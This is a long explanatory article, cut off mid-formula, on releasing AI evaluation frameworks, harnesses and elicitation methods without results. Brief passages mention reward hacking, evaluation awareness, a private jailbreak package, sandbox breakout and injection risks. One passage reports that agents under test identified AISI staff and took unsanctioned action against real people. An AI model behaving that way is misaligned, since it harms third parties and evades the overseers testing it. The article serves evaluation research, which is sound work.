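# Open-sourcing AI evaluation harnesses and methods without the evaluation results

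## The parts of an AI evaluation and what it means to release them separately

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, governments run them to learn about risks such as models helping with cyberattacks, and researchers use them to compare models. An evaluation consists of problems, software that gives the problems to a model, choices about how much effort to put into getting the model's best performance, and a way of scoring the answers. Running the evaluation on a model produces scores and a detailed record of the run.

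An organisation can publish a test without publishing the scores. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), a government body that tests advanced models, did this in May 2024. It released Inspect, the software it uses to write its tests, under an open-source licence that lets anyone use and change the code. It has since published more of the tools it uses with Inspect.

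How much outsiders can learn about a developer's own models from such a release depends on which parts of the evaluation are included. They may learn a lot or almost nothing. The choice of parts also affects who benefits, which could be smaller developers that could not have built the tools themselves, independent evaluators, or the developer's rivals.

### One test from start to finish

Capture the flag is a common security exercise in which the player must get past a computer's defences to retrieve a secret string, the flag. It also suits AI agents, which are models that use tools over many steps instead of answering once. *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025), a set of notes on a talk by Inspect's creator JJ Allaire, describes one such test. The model gets a command line and Python inside a container, an isolated computing environment, and must work out for itself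 how to complete the challenge.

Each challenge comes from a *task set*, which contains the problems and any reference answers. In the documentation of the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, a task set is typically a table with an input column and a target column. For a capture-the-flag task, the input might be a sentence saying that a flag is inside a locked archive, and the target would be the flag. The score will overstate the model's skill if there is *contamination*, meaning that this archive was in the model's training data or that the model can look up a walkthrough during the test.

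A language model takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot open an archive unaided. The *harness* is the code around the model that lets it act: prompts, tools, memory, retries and a control loop. The harness sends the model the instruction and a list of tools. The model replies with a command, and the harness runs it and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. Many sources call this code a "scaffold". Some older projects use "harness" for a whole *evaluation framework*, a general software library, such as Inspect, for building and running evaluations of any model.

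Evaluators also have to choose the wording of the prompt and the number of steps and attempts to allow. *Elicitation* means adjusting prompts, tools, settings and budget so that the test shows what the model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists five ways to do this: rewriting prompts, tuning parameters such as temperature (which governs how predictable the output is), training the model further on similar tasks, breaking its safeguards, and building a better harness. It says the institute still has a long way to go before it could claim to elicit the most that a motivated user might get out of a model.

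The model's commands run in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment (here, the container), so that a mistaken or hostile command cannot damage the evaluator's machines. When the model submits a string, a *grader* determines whether it counts as a success. For this test, the grader can be a line of code that compares the string with the flag. Open-ended answers can't be checked this way, so an evaluator writes a *rubric*, a list of criteria, and gives it to a human expert or to a *model judge*, a language model that acts as the grader. The UK AI Security Institute has domain experts write its rubrics and calibrates its model judges against scores from human experts.

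An exact check can still mislead. If a stray file contains a copy of the flag, a model that finds it can pass without solving the challenge. This is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score through a shortcut that the evaluator did not intend. A model may also recognise from the familiar format of a capture-the-flag exercise that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*) and behave differently as a result.

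At the end, the framework writes a *log*. According to Husain, an Inspect log contains task and model details, the steps the harness applied, each sample's input, output and score, the aggregated results, and any errors. For an agent, the log viewer also shows the full history of messages and tool calls. The score for one challenge is pass or fail, and the score for the task set is usually a percentage. *Results* means the scores for a particular model and the logs behind them, and *method* means everything else: the framework, tasks, harness, elicitation and grading.

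A full log contains the prompts and the tool calls, so an organisation that publishes its logs also publishes its tasks and much of its harness.

### Four kinds of disclosure

Method and results can each be public or private, which gives four combinations, and all four occur.

Stanford University's HELM project released its results along with its software. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models on 42 "scenarios", or use cases such as answering questions or summarising news, and published every raw prompt and model output, which let outsiders audit the results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reran three models on fourteen of HELM's tests and compared the scores item by item with the official ones. On a test of factual recall, about 92 percent of the scores agreed, roughly what one would expect when models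 sample their answers at random. On a test of reasoning, the official outputs of the Pythia model family were blank and had scored zero, whereas the rerun produced real text and low but non-zero scores. With HELM's code alone, an outsider could have rerun the test but would have had no original outputs to compare with the new ones, and with the average scores alone, they would have seen only a weak model.

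Inspect's launch is the clearest example of a method-only release. The software included components for prompting, tool use and grading, but no evaluation results for any company's model. AISI separately reported results from testing four large language models from major companies. Because the four categories describe releases, one organisation can appear in several of them.

OpenAI made two of these kinds of release in a single web page. In its March 2023 launch post, *GPT-4*, the company reported that GPT-4 scored 40 percent higher than its latest GPT-3.5 on "internal adversarial factuality evaluations". Here OpenAI released only the results. Readers learn the relative improvement, but without the questions they cannot tell how hard the evaluations were or whether another developer's model would do well on them. Later in the same post, OpenAI announced that it was open-sourcing its evaluation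 framework.

When an organisation releases neither, the public learns at most that testing took place. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the US government's main contact with industry on testing commercial AI. It has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that remain unreleased, according to NIST, the US standards institute. Reports on others among the 40 may exist or follow, but outsiders cannot look up the score of a model that its developer has not released or announced. Sometimes the subject rules out openness. Anthropic writes in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that it asked the US National Nuclear Security Administration to assess its models because information about nuclear weapons is too sensitive for a private firm to handle well alone. The announcement gives one figure, 96 percent accuracy in preliminary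 testing, but this measures how well a filter sorts worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones, not the models' knowledge of weapons.

### How a method divides

"We have open-sourced our evaluations" can mean several things, because an evaluation method has parts that can be released separately. OpenAI describes its Evals project as a framework and an open registry of tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released the Inspect framework first and, later in 2024, a collection of ready-made tests for it. The collection included most of the benchmarks (standard task sets with an agreed way of scoring) that leading developers commonly report. Publishing a collection of mostly well-known benchmarks does not commit AISI to publishing the tests it writes for its own assessments of unreleased models.

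AISI has also kept some elicitation methods private. Husain mentions "sheppard", an internal AISI package of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its refusals. Each technique plugs into Inspect as a component, and Allaire's slides showed one placed in a security test just before the step that calls the model. Anyone can therefore see where the private component fits and write a substitute without learning what AISI's version contains.

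The opposite arrangement, with public tasks and undocumented elicitation, is older and may be harder to notice. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked at the scores that the makers of the Mistral and Llama models reported on ARC, a public set of multiple-choice science questions. Prompts for such questions commonly either list the lettered options for the model to choose from or have the model complete the question without seeing the list. By comparing scores, the researchers inferred that the developers had listed the options. This was a reasonable choice, but the researchers found no technical report that mentioned it. In their own runs, changing the prompt style moved the score of one Mistral model, Mixtral, from about 57 to about 81 percent. People who tried to replicate the published scores were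 using the same questions as the developers but a different style of prompt.

Biderman and colleagues conclude that researchers should release the exact evaluation code whenever they can, because a written description almost always omits some small choice that affects the score. They accept that this is difficult when the code is entangled with a company's internal systems. If researchers can't release the code, Biderman and colleagues ask them to share the full prompts, which they consider necessary but not enough, along with the generation settings, the rules for extracting an answer from the output, and an account of how much they tuned the prompts and on which models.

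A developer has an understandable reason to withhold its elicitation notes. Tasks and graders can exist without any particular model, but elicitation notes are partly about one, so they are probably the part of a method closest to being a result. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, settles its task descriptions and scoring rules before it receives a model. It leaves final prompts, tool set-ups and parameters out of that advance plan because staff can only tune them once they have the model.

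The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its own releases as partial. *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, which announces a guide to the infrastructure around Inspect, refers to open-sourcing "parts of the research stack", sharing methods "where we can", and linking to code where open code exists.

### From EleutherAI's harness to Inspect

Open evaluation frameworks began as a way to make scores comparable. EleutherAI, a research group known for openly released language models, archived the first version of its software on 2 September 2021 as *A framework for few-shot language model evaluation*. ("Few-shot" means that the prompt includes a few worked examples.) The group calls it the LM Evaluation Harness, using "harness" in its older, wider sense. EleutherAI's *Evaluating LLMs* gives three reasons for the software: minor implementation details often determine a model's score, papers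 often lack the code to replicate their tests, and a shared codebase lets researchers give every model exactly the same inputs. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain the software, say it is meant to run any benchmark on any model, and they deliberately leave it to others to decide which benchmarks matter.

HELM, released in November 2022, listed what a language model should be tested on and reported the results of those tests. Liang and colleagues found that models had previously been tested on an average of only 17.9 percent of HELM's core scenarios. The papers introducing two prominent models, Google's T5 and one from Anthropic, had no evaluation datasets in common. HELM raised the average to 96 percent, which took $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones. Anyone who only wants to read the outputs can do so without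 repeating those runs. When only the method is released, each user has to run the tests to get any outputs.

OpenAI Evals followed in March 2023, from a company that sells models. OpenAI used the framework internally to find shortcomings in its models and to catch new versions that had got worse at something. It opened the code so that anyone could report failures and help guide improvements, and it hoped users would contribute benchmarks. As an example, it supplied ten logic puzzles that GPT-4 gets wrong. This is an unusually direct statement of self-interest, but not a disreputable one, since outsiders get a free tool while OpenAI gets hard tests for its next model.

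The UK's AI Safety Institute released Inspect on 10 May 2024, and the people involved gave several reasons for it. In the UK government's press release, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, spoke of British leadership in making AI safe. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that collaboration on safety testing needs a shared and accessible approach. He presented the release as a way to contribute back to open-source AI, and named EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX and Pythia among the projects that had inspired it. In the UK AI Security Institute's later announcement, Allaire said he wanted a strong technical foundation on which governments, researchers and AI companies could work together. In the talk that Husain wrote up, Allaire gave reproducibility as the motive, much as EleutherAI had. Because Allaire was the engineer,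 his reasons are better evidence of why the tool exists than Donelan's. None of these reasons is an argument for keeping results private, and the tool seems to have been released separately from results simply because a general tool can ship without anybody's scores.

### When the harness became part of what is measured

Most of the tests in these early frameworks put a question to a model and marked the reply. Liang and colleagues could therefore say they were evaluating the language model, "not a scenario-specific system". They gave every model the same simple prompts, usually with five worked examples, and acknowledged that more elaborate prompting would have produced stronger results. The code around the model affected scores even then, as the ARC episode showed, but evaluators could hold it constant.

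Agent tests make that much harder. A model without tools cannot attempt a capture-the-flag challenge, so someone must decide which tools it gets, how much it remembers and what happens after an error. None of these choices has an obviously neutral setting. An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness. Using one harness for every model does not make the comparison neutral, because a harness can suit one model better than another. In results that Batzner and colleagues compiled from CORE-Bench Hard, replacing the benchmark's own harness with Anthropic's Claude Code raised accuracy substantially for one version of Claude Opus and lowered it for another.

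The tasks, prompt and grader are nearly the whole method of a question-and-answer test, but a developer that publishes the tasks and grader for an agent test without its harness has withheld part of what it measured. The developer may have commercial reasons to keep the harness private. Claude Code, for example, is also a product that Anthropic sells, and a harness that a company has tuned around its own models can help a competitor in a way that a list of questions can't.

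## Packaging a harness so that others can run it

A harness that works inside one company may have run only on that company's machines and models. For outsiders to use it, someone has to make it work with other developers' models, prevent the model's commands from reaching the user's files, and continue to fix it as the software it depends on changes. Inspect's design deals with much of this, but the need for fixes continues, and the people who maintain Inspect's collection of tests have twice restricted what they accept from outsiders.

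### How an Inspect task fits together

An Inspect evaluation is a short Python program that defines a *task*. The task combines a dataset (the table of inputs and targets), a *solver* and a *scorer* (Inspect's name for a grader). The solver takes the input and produces a final answer. The simplest solver sends the input to the model and collects the reply, and users can chain several solvers together. An example in the UK AI Security Institute's documentation tests whether a model can keep track of what other people believe. The first solver tells the model to reason step by step, the next collects its answer, and the last has the model criticise that answer. In an agent test, the solver is the control loop with its tools, so it contains most of the harness.

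Here is the capture-the-flag test with the locked archive, in pseudocode that simplifies Inspect's real syntax:

```
1  task locked_archive:
2      dataset = load_table("challenges.csv")      # columns: input, target
3      solver  = agent_loop(tools=[shell, python], step_limit=50)
4      scorer  = matches_target()
5      sandbox = container("challenge_files")      # holds the locked archives
6
7  run locked_archive with model = "company_A/model_1"
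8  run locked_archive with model = "company_B/model_2"
```

Line 2 loads the challenges and their flags. Line 3 sets up the agent loop with two tools and a 50-step limit. Line 4 compares the string that the model submits with the flag, and line 5 starts a container with the archive inside it.

The user names the model when starting the run, as in lines 7 and 8, not in any of these lines. Inspect's provider layer handles the differences between companies' services. The user needs an access key for the service and usually a small extra package. They can also run the same task on a model hosted on their own hardware.

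By default, Inspect writes a log of each run to a folder on the user's machine, so publishing the task publishes nothing about the runs unless someone copies that folder too. Other Python packages can add model providers, kinds of sandbox and places to store datasets, prompts and logs, and Inspect treats these additions like its own components. Developers can connect an agent built in another framework, such as LangChain, through a bridge instead of rewriting it.

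### What changes when one part is private

If the developer wants to keep its dataset private, the public version of the task needs a different line 2 and, in this case, a different line 5:

```
2      dataset = load_table("two_examples.csv")    # full table stays private
5      sandbox = container("example_files")        # real archives stay private
```

Line 5 is easy to forget. In an agent test, a file in the container is often part of the problem, so a developer that withholds the table but publishes the container has published that file and possibly the flag. The dataset can also contain part of the grader. Inspect's target column may hold either a literal answer or guidance for grading an open-ended one, and in the second case withholding the table also withholds the guidance.

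Keeping the solver private changes only one line:

```
3      solver  = basic_agent()                     # developer's own runs use a private agent
```

Anyone can still run this version, but nothing in the public code shows how far the basic agent falls short of the private one.

AISI's rules for outside contributors make this substitution fairly easy. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* (Black, Arbeid and colleagues) sets out what people must supply when they submit a test to the institute's suite on autonomous capabilities. Contributors should use Inspect's basic agent by default. If a custom agent would materially improve performance, they should build one and put it in a separate file. A contributor who later wants to publish the test without the custom agent can leave out that file and go back to the default.

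Real evaluations aren't always this easy to separate into parts. Arcadia Impact, a London organisation working under contract to AISI, was for some time responsible for Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made tests for Inspect. Its funding appeal from autumn 2025, *Inspect Evals*, summarised feedback from six AISI staff and two at AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Users wanted to modify the tests, but changing a scorer, solver or sandbox often meant editing the source code, which caused errors. A developer planning a partial release should probably try making the substitution itself before assuming that outsiders can.

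### Sandboxes and the wider infrastructure

The UK AI Security Institute released its sandboxing toolkit for Inspect in August 2025. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that some existing sandboxes let a model run Python safely but cut it off from the internet or the file system. An agent doing a long task may need both, and the evaluator cannot easily predict which tools the agent will use.

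Inspect and the model both run outside the sandbox, and Inspect sends the model's commands into it. Evaluators can therefore change the sandbox without changing how they call the model. AISI acknowledges that an agent inside the sandbox might in future try an injection attack on Inspect's own code.

The toolkit has three plugins. The Docker Compose plugin runs a test in one or more containers and is the easiest to start with. The Kubernetes plugin handles more complex environments and starts or stops containers as demand changes. The Proxmox plugin is for high-risk tests and uses virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems and give stronger isolation than containers. AISI also published a protocol for choosing between the plugins. Evaluators following it consider separately which tools the model may use, how hard it would be for the model to break out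 into the host machine, and what the model can reach over a network.

A group that installs the plugins still has to make those choices well. In April 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), its engineers ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite their initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one human operator, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. AISI later disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. On 1 October 2026, it described recent security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained. Outside groups that use the plugins therefore get useful tools but also take on a security problem that AISI is still working on.

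A framework and a sandbox are not enough to run evaluations at scale. Somebody has to supply computers, manage access to paid models, keep track of spending and store the data. The Engineering Playbook, which AISI released on 18 June 2026, is a guide to all of this. It divides the infrastructure into five layers:

| Layer | What it covers | Open code |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Writing and running reproducible tests | Inspect and Inspect Evals |
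| Isolate | Containment that matches the risk of the test | The sandboxing plugins |
| Connect | Calls to model providers, with auditing and cost control | None named |
| Run | The researcher's machine, data and computing power, and the route to a deployed application | None named |
| Scale | Hosting the largest open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on supercomputers | None named |

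The right-hand column is partly inferred. In its announcement, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) promises technical explanations of every layer but names no software for Connect, Run or Scale. These layers may include some code, and they probably depend more on the organisation than the first two do. A set-up for auditing calls to model providers has to fit one organisation's accounts and security rules, so AISI can describe its own more easily than it can package it for others.

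AISI says that researchers can adopt single components and that organisations can use the five layers as a reference design for a whole platform. It calls the Playbook a snapshot of current practice and plans to update it. The difference between code and a description matters to someone judging a release, because outsiders can run code and find out where it fails, while two teams that follow the same description may build different things.

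Even for the public tests, the Inspect Evals maintainers recommend about 100 gigabytes of free disk space, and a few of the container-based tests need up to 32 gigabytes of memory.

### Keeping the tests working

Before Inspect Evals, many organisations had written their own versions of the same benchmarks. Allaire, in *Announcing Inspect Evals*, complained that this led to duplicated work and a lack of peer review. A shared version avoids this but needs a maintainer. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe what they learned at Arcadia Impact from eight months of maintaining more than 70 evaluations.

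Volunteers did much of the work, in five-week cohorts of five to ten engineers under one project manager. Each contributor first wrote a plan covering the test's scope, its scoring and how they would check it. They converted the benchmark from its original paper or code only after the plan had been reviewed. Pairs of volunteers then checked each other's work on part of the data. Reviewers also read logs by hand to confirm that an advanced model or a person could complete some of the problems. In this way they caught broken tools, which lower scores for reasons unrelated to the model, and possible reward hacking, which raises them.

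Contributors also ran advanced models on each test and checked whether the scores fell within 5 percent of those from the original version. The scores often fell outside that range, and Abbas and colleagues explain that authors frequently leave out details such as the temperature setting or the exact version of the model's service. Contributors used the full dataset where they could afford it. Otherwise they took a random sample that cost at most $100 or covered 10 to 20 percent of the data, and accepted that they might miss rare but important cases.

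This check is impossible without a published score. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* asks for a baseline result from at least one advanced model and warns that the project may reject an evaluation without one unless there is a strong strategic need for the evaluation. Black and colleagues require a log in which a model or a human completes at least one problem, because reviewers otherwise cannot easily tell a very hard task from a broken one. Both requirements are awkward for a developer that wants to release only its method, but neither requires results from its own models. The developer can instead publish a score for an open-weight model and a log of a person doing the task. Inspect's "human agent" component gives people the same computing tasks as models.

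A test that works when its author publishes it can break later. Arcadia Impact describes how version 4.0.0 of a widely used Hugging Face package stopped some evaluations from running at all. Other package changes are worse because the test keeps running but behaves differently, and nobody notices. A test's data can also disappear. The Inspect Evals catalogue still lists a set of 12,500 competition mathematics problems, with a note that the dataset was taken down after a copyright complaint from The Art of Problem Solving, an education company. The test's code is intact, but it can no longer load the dataset.

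Black and colleagues ask authors to guard against some of this by specifying the exact version of every package the test depends on. That works for a single test, but when dozens of tests share an installation, two may need different versions of the same package.

### How many times to repeat a test

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so one run of a test may give a score that is too high or too low by chance. Repeating every question makes the score more reliable, but each repeat costs money. Abbas and colleagues' method for deciding when to stop repeating questions uses an equation from Evan Miller of Anthropic.

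They pick 100 questions at random and run the model ten times on each. For question *i*, the variance of the ten scores, σᵢ², measures how inconsistent the model is on that question. E[σᵢ²] is the average of these variances over all the questions. Each question also has a mean score, and Var(x̄) is the variance of those means, which measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model. The number of runs per question, K, is large enough when

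E[σᵢ²] / K ≪ Var(x̄)

where ≪ stands for "much smaller than". The reasoning becomes clearer from the variance of the overall score. If there are *n* questions and the model answers each of them K times, that variance is

(Var(x̄) + E[σᵢ²] / K) / n

More repeats shrink only the second term in the bracket. Suppose a model passes half of its attempts overall, E[σᵢ²] is 0.10 and Var(x̄) is 0.15. With 100 questions and one run of each question, the standard error of the score is 5.0 percentage points. Five runs reduce it to 4.1 points and ten runs to 4.0, and no number of repeats can bring it below 3.9. Beyond about five runs per question, the evaluator in this example would do better to spend the money on new questions.

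The symbol ≪ has no fixed cut-off, so evaluators have to decide how small is small enough. The UK AI Security Institute has since released *optstop*, a tool that continues a test where uncertainty is high and stops it where estimates are precise or stable enough.

The formula is less useful for agent tests, which often have few tasks of very different kinds. If an agent fails every task on every run, both variances are zero, and the formula can't distinguish tasks that are too hard from tools that don't work. In that case, Abbas and colleagues require contributors to read the logs and look for faults they could fix.

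### Who may submit code

By September 2025 Inspect Evals had more than 90 evaluations and very few staff. Arcadia Impact had asked AISI to fund three full-time-equivalent staff, up from one and a half, but got enough for 1.2 because of budget limits and a new requirement to include VAT. Arcadia expected to have about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed just to answer bug reports and code submissions promptly. Donors met its appeal for $50,000 in temporary funding, although two of them said a larger funder should take over.

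The collection kept growing until 8 May 2026, when the maintainers stopped accepting new evaluation code. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that maintaining quality and compatibility in a single package of over 120 evaluations was "not sustainable". Users wanted tests to stay the same over time and be easy to install, but fixing the versions of every test's dependencies created conflicts between tests. Users also wanted reliable tests, but thoroughly reviewing every submission made it too hard to contribute.

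Authors now keep new evaluations in their own public repositories and submit a short file that points to them. The file identifies one exact version of the code, so later changes do not silently alter the test that users run. Automated checks confirm that this version exists. Anthropic's Claude then reviews new entries and major changes to check that the description matches the code and that the code does nothing dangerous, such as stealing passwords. According to Inspect Evals, the reviewer also checks that each task has a dataset and a scorer. A solver is not on that list, so a developer could apparently register a task and keep its agent private.

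The change makes each author responsible for maintenance. This is more realistic for a small team, but it gives users a weaker guarantee because most quality checks no longer block a submission. If a developer publishes a test and then abandons it, the listing will point to old code.

The second restriction applies to changes to the existing collection. After the May announcement, the contribution guide still let anyone submit bug fixes and updates. By 25 September, when the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) came out, the project accepted code only from contributors it had approved in advance. Anyone else who finds a fault must now report it and upload logs that demonstrate it. The release also names a new maintainer, Generality Labs, a London non-profit that builds tools for evaluating AI risks.

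The maintainers give no reason for the approval rule, and the notice is the same in the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released in November. A shortage of reviewers is a likely explanation, given the staffing problems a year earlier, and AI-written code may have added to the load, but both explanations are guesses. In the contribution guide, the maintainers encourage people to use coding agents but require a human to review and test the code before submitting it. They also ask contributors not to have an AI answer the maintainers' comments.

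The rule has a drawback, because outsiders had previously done a lot of the work. Manifund's grant report *1 month full time contributing software to inspect* describes one programmer who spent seven months on Inspect and related projects instead of the planned two. The maintainers accepted 56 of the programmer's changes, 25 of them in Inspect Evals. The rule also creates a small problem for a developer that keeps its results private. If it finds a bug while testing an unreleased model, it won't want to share the log that demonstrates the bug, so it would first have to reproduce the bug on a public model.

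### When the framework changes

METR, a research non-profit that measures how well AI agents work on their own, wrote a framework called Vivaria in 2023 and later replaced it with Inspect. METR published enough about the switch to show how much changing frameworks can affect scores.

METR's main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave new estimates for 14 models, some very different from the old ones. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. But METR had changed the framework and the tasks at the same time. The task set grew from 170 to 228, with 73 tasks added and 15 removed, and another 53 were updated. Readers could not tell from the new estimates alone which change had caused the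 differences.

To find out, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both frameworks, and three of those models on the new tasks in both. The table gives the time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
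| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | not run | not run |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | not run | not run |

OpenAI's o3 shows why this was worth doing. Moving to Inspect with the old tasks lowered its time horizon by 16 minutes, and changing the tasks then raised it by about 40. The published change alone, from 94 to 121 minutes, would not have shown that the two changes had opposite effects.

METR also tested whether the differences on the old tasks could be due to chance. It took each task's score in Vivaria, subtracted the score in Inspect, and checked whether the average difference was clearly above or below zero. Abbas and colleagues recommend the same approach for comparing two models. The standard error of the average difference is SD/√N, where SD is the standard deviation of the differences and N is the number of tasks. Comparing each task only with itself removes the variation in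 difficulty between tasks, so the test can detect smaller effects.

GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. METR thinks these models were somewhat sensitive to the harness, including its prompts, and happened to perform slightly better with Vivaria's. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon moved by 42 minutes, more than o3's, but its scores showed no significant difference. This is likely because the old set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so a few results could move a strong model's horizon a lot.

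METR attributes most of the overall change to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and a relatively small share to the framework. All three models scored almost the same in both frameworks on the new tasks, which supports this. The result is less reassuring for anyone checking a single model against a threshold, because GPT-4o's horizon on the old tasks fell by about a third even though the model and the tasks were the same.

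METR did not re-run 19 of the 33 models that had old estimates. Some were no longer available, some had been far from the best when they came out, and the oldest would have needed major changes to the harness. METR therefore keeps the old and new estimates as separate series. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* labels them 1.0 and 1.1 and links to the raw data and analysis code. Inspect Evals has a similar rule that contributors should raise a task's version number whenever a change could affect its results.

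Version numbers are especially useful when the scores are private. METR's readers can look up both sets of estimates and see which ones changed. If a developer updates its public harness but keeps its scores private, outsiders cannot tell whether an earlier claim about a model still holds under the new version, and they cannot run the test themselves once the developer has withdrawn the model. Even without publishing scores, a developer can state which versions of the framework, tasks and agent it used for each claim.

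## Publishing elicitation methods

An outsider can install a harness correctly, run it without errors and still get a score far below what the model can do. The code may leave the user to decide how long the agent can work, or its defaults may suit one company's models better than another's. Elicitation notes record these choices and the reasons for them. The notes matter more when the developer keeps its results private. Biderman and colleagues could work out which style of prompt Mistral had used because Mistral had published a score to compare with theirs. Without a published score, a user who gets a low score has no obvious reason to doubt it.

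### What the harness lets the model remember

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. The score reflects how few actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, built a minimal harness to compare different companies' models on the same terms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent with this harness. The result puzzled OpenAI, which says the same model had solved open problems in mathematics.

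In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI traced much of the problem to two features of the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the public games with the reasoning retained and with *compaction*, which replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

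Neither feature was a bug, and anyone who ran ARC Prize's code would have got a similarly low score. They lacked the knowledge that OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning. OpenAI found a similar effect in cyberattacks, a more worrying domain. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 does better on OpenAI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to attack, when the harness uses compaction.

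OpenAI has a commercial interest in harnesses that suit its own models, so ARC Prize's own later comparison is useful. The table, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, covers the benchmark's semi-private games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Gap (points) |
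|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

The best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different effort settings. The adapter also cost less at every effort level, at roughly $17,000 to $23,000 a run compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard harness. Because the adapter changes both compaction and the retention of reasoning, the table can't show how much each contributes to the gain.

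ARC Prize reports both scores because the Standard harness compares models under one neutral interface, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Comparisons can mislead when they don't say which harness produced each score. Many reports set Astra's 99.9 percent, from the adapter, beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, from the Standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the news site TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had done so. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness.

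### How long the agent can work

An agent's budget is usually a limit on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. According to OpenAI, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens on AISI's cyber ranges improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI gives no starting scores with this maximum gain, so readers cannot tell how many more attack steps the agents completed.

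The Last Ones, one of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s ranges, has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI reports that no model it tested completed this range on a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would therefore have recorded no completions by any of these models. However, results at large budgets tend to come from fewer runs. In one chart of range results, AISI averaged 15 runs of Claude Opus 4.5 up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million.

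A larger inference budget does not always raise scores. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) reports results for six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks, with each model running every task ten times. The researchers used one simple harness throughout, with large token limits, compaction and permission to submit more than one answer. They avoided benchmark-specific tricks because they wanted to see what general methods could achieve. The table compares the models' scores at the budgets evaluators typically use with their scores at the higher limits.

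| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
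| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely. The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small because McFadyen and colleagues start from the top of the range of token budgets that evaluators already use, and most of the improvement happens before that point. In its summary of this research, AISI starts from a lower budget and says that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25 percent. On HealthBench, every model's performance levelled off within 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra budget helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

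Evaluators can check whether their own budget was large enough. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the token limit with the score at half the limit:

g = (score at limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

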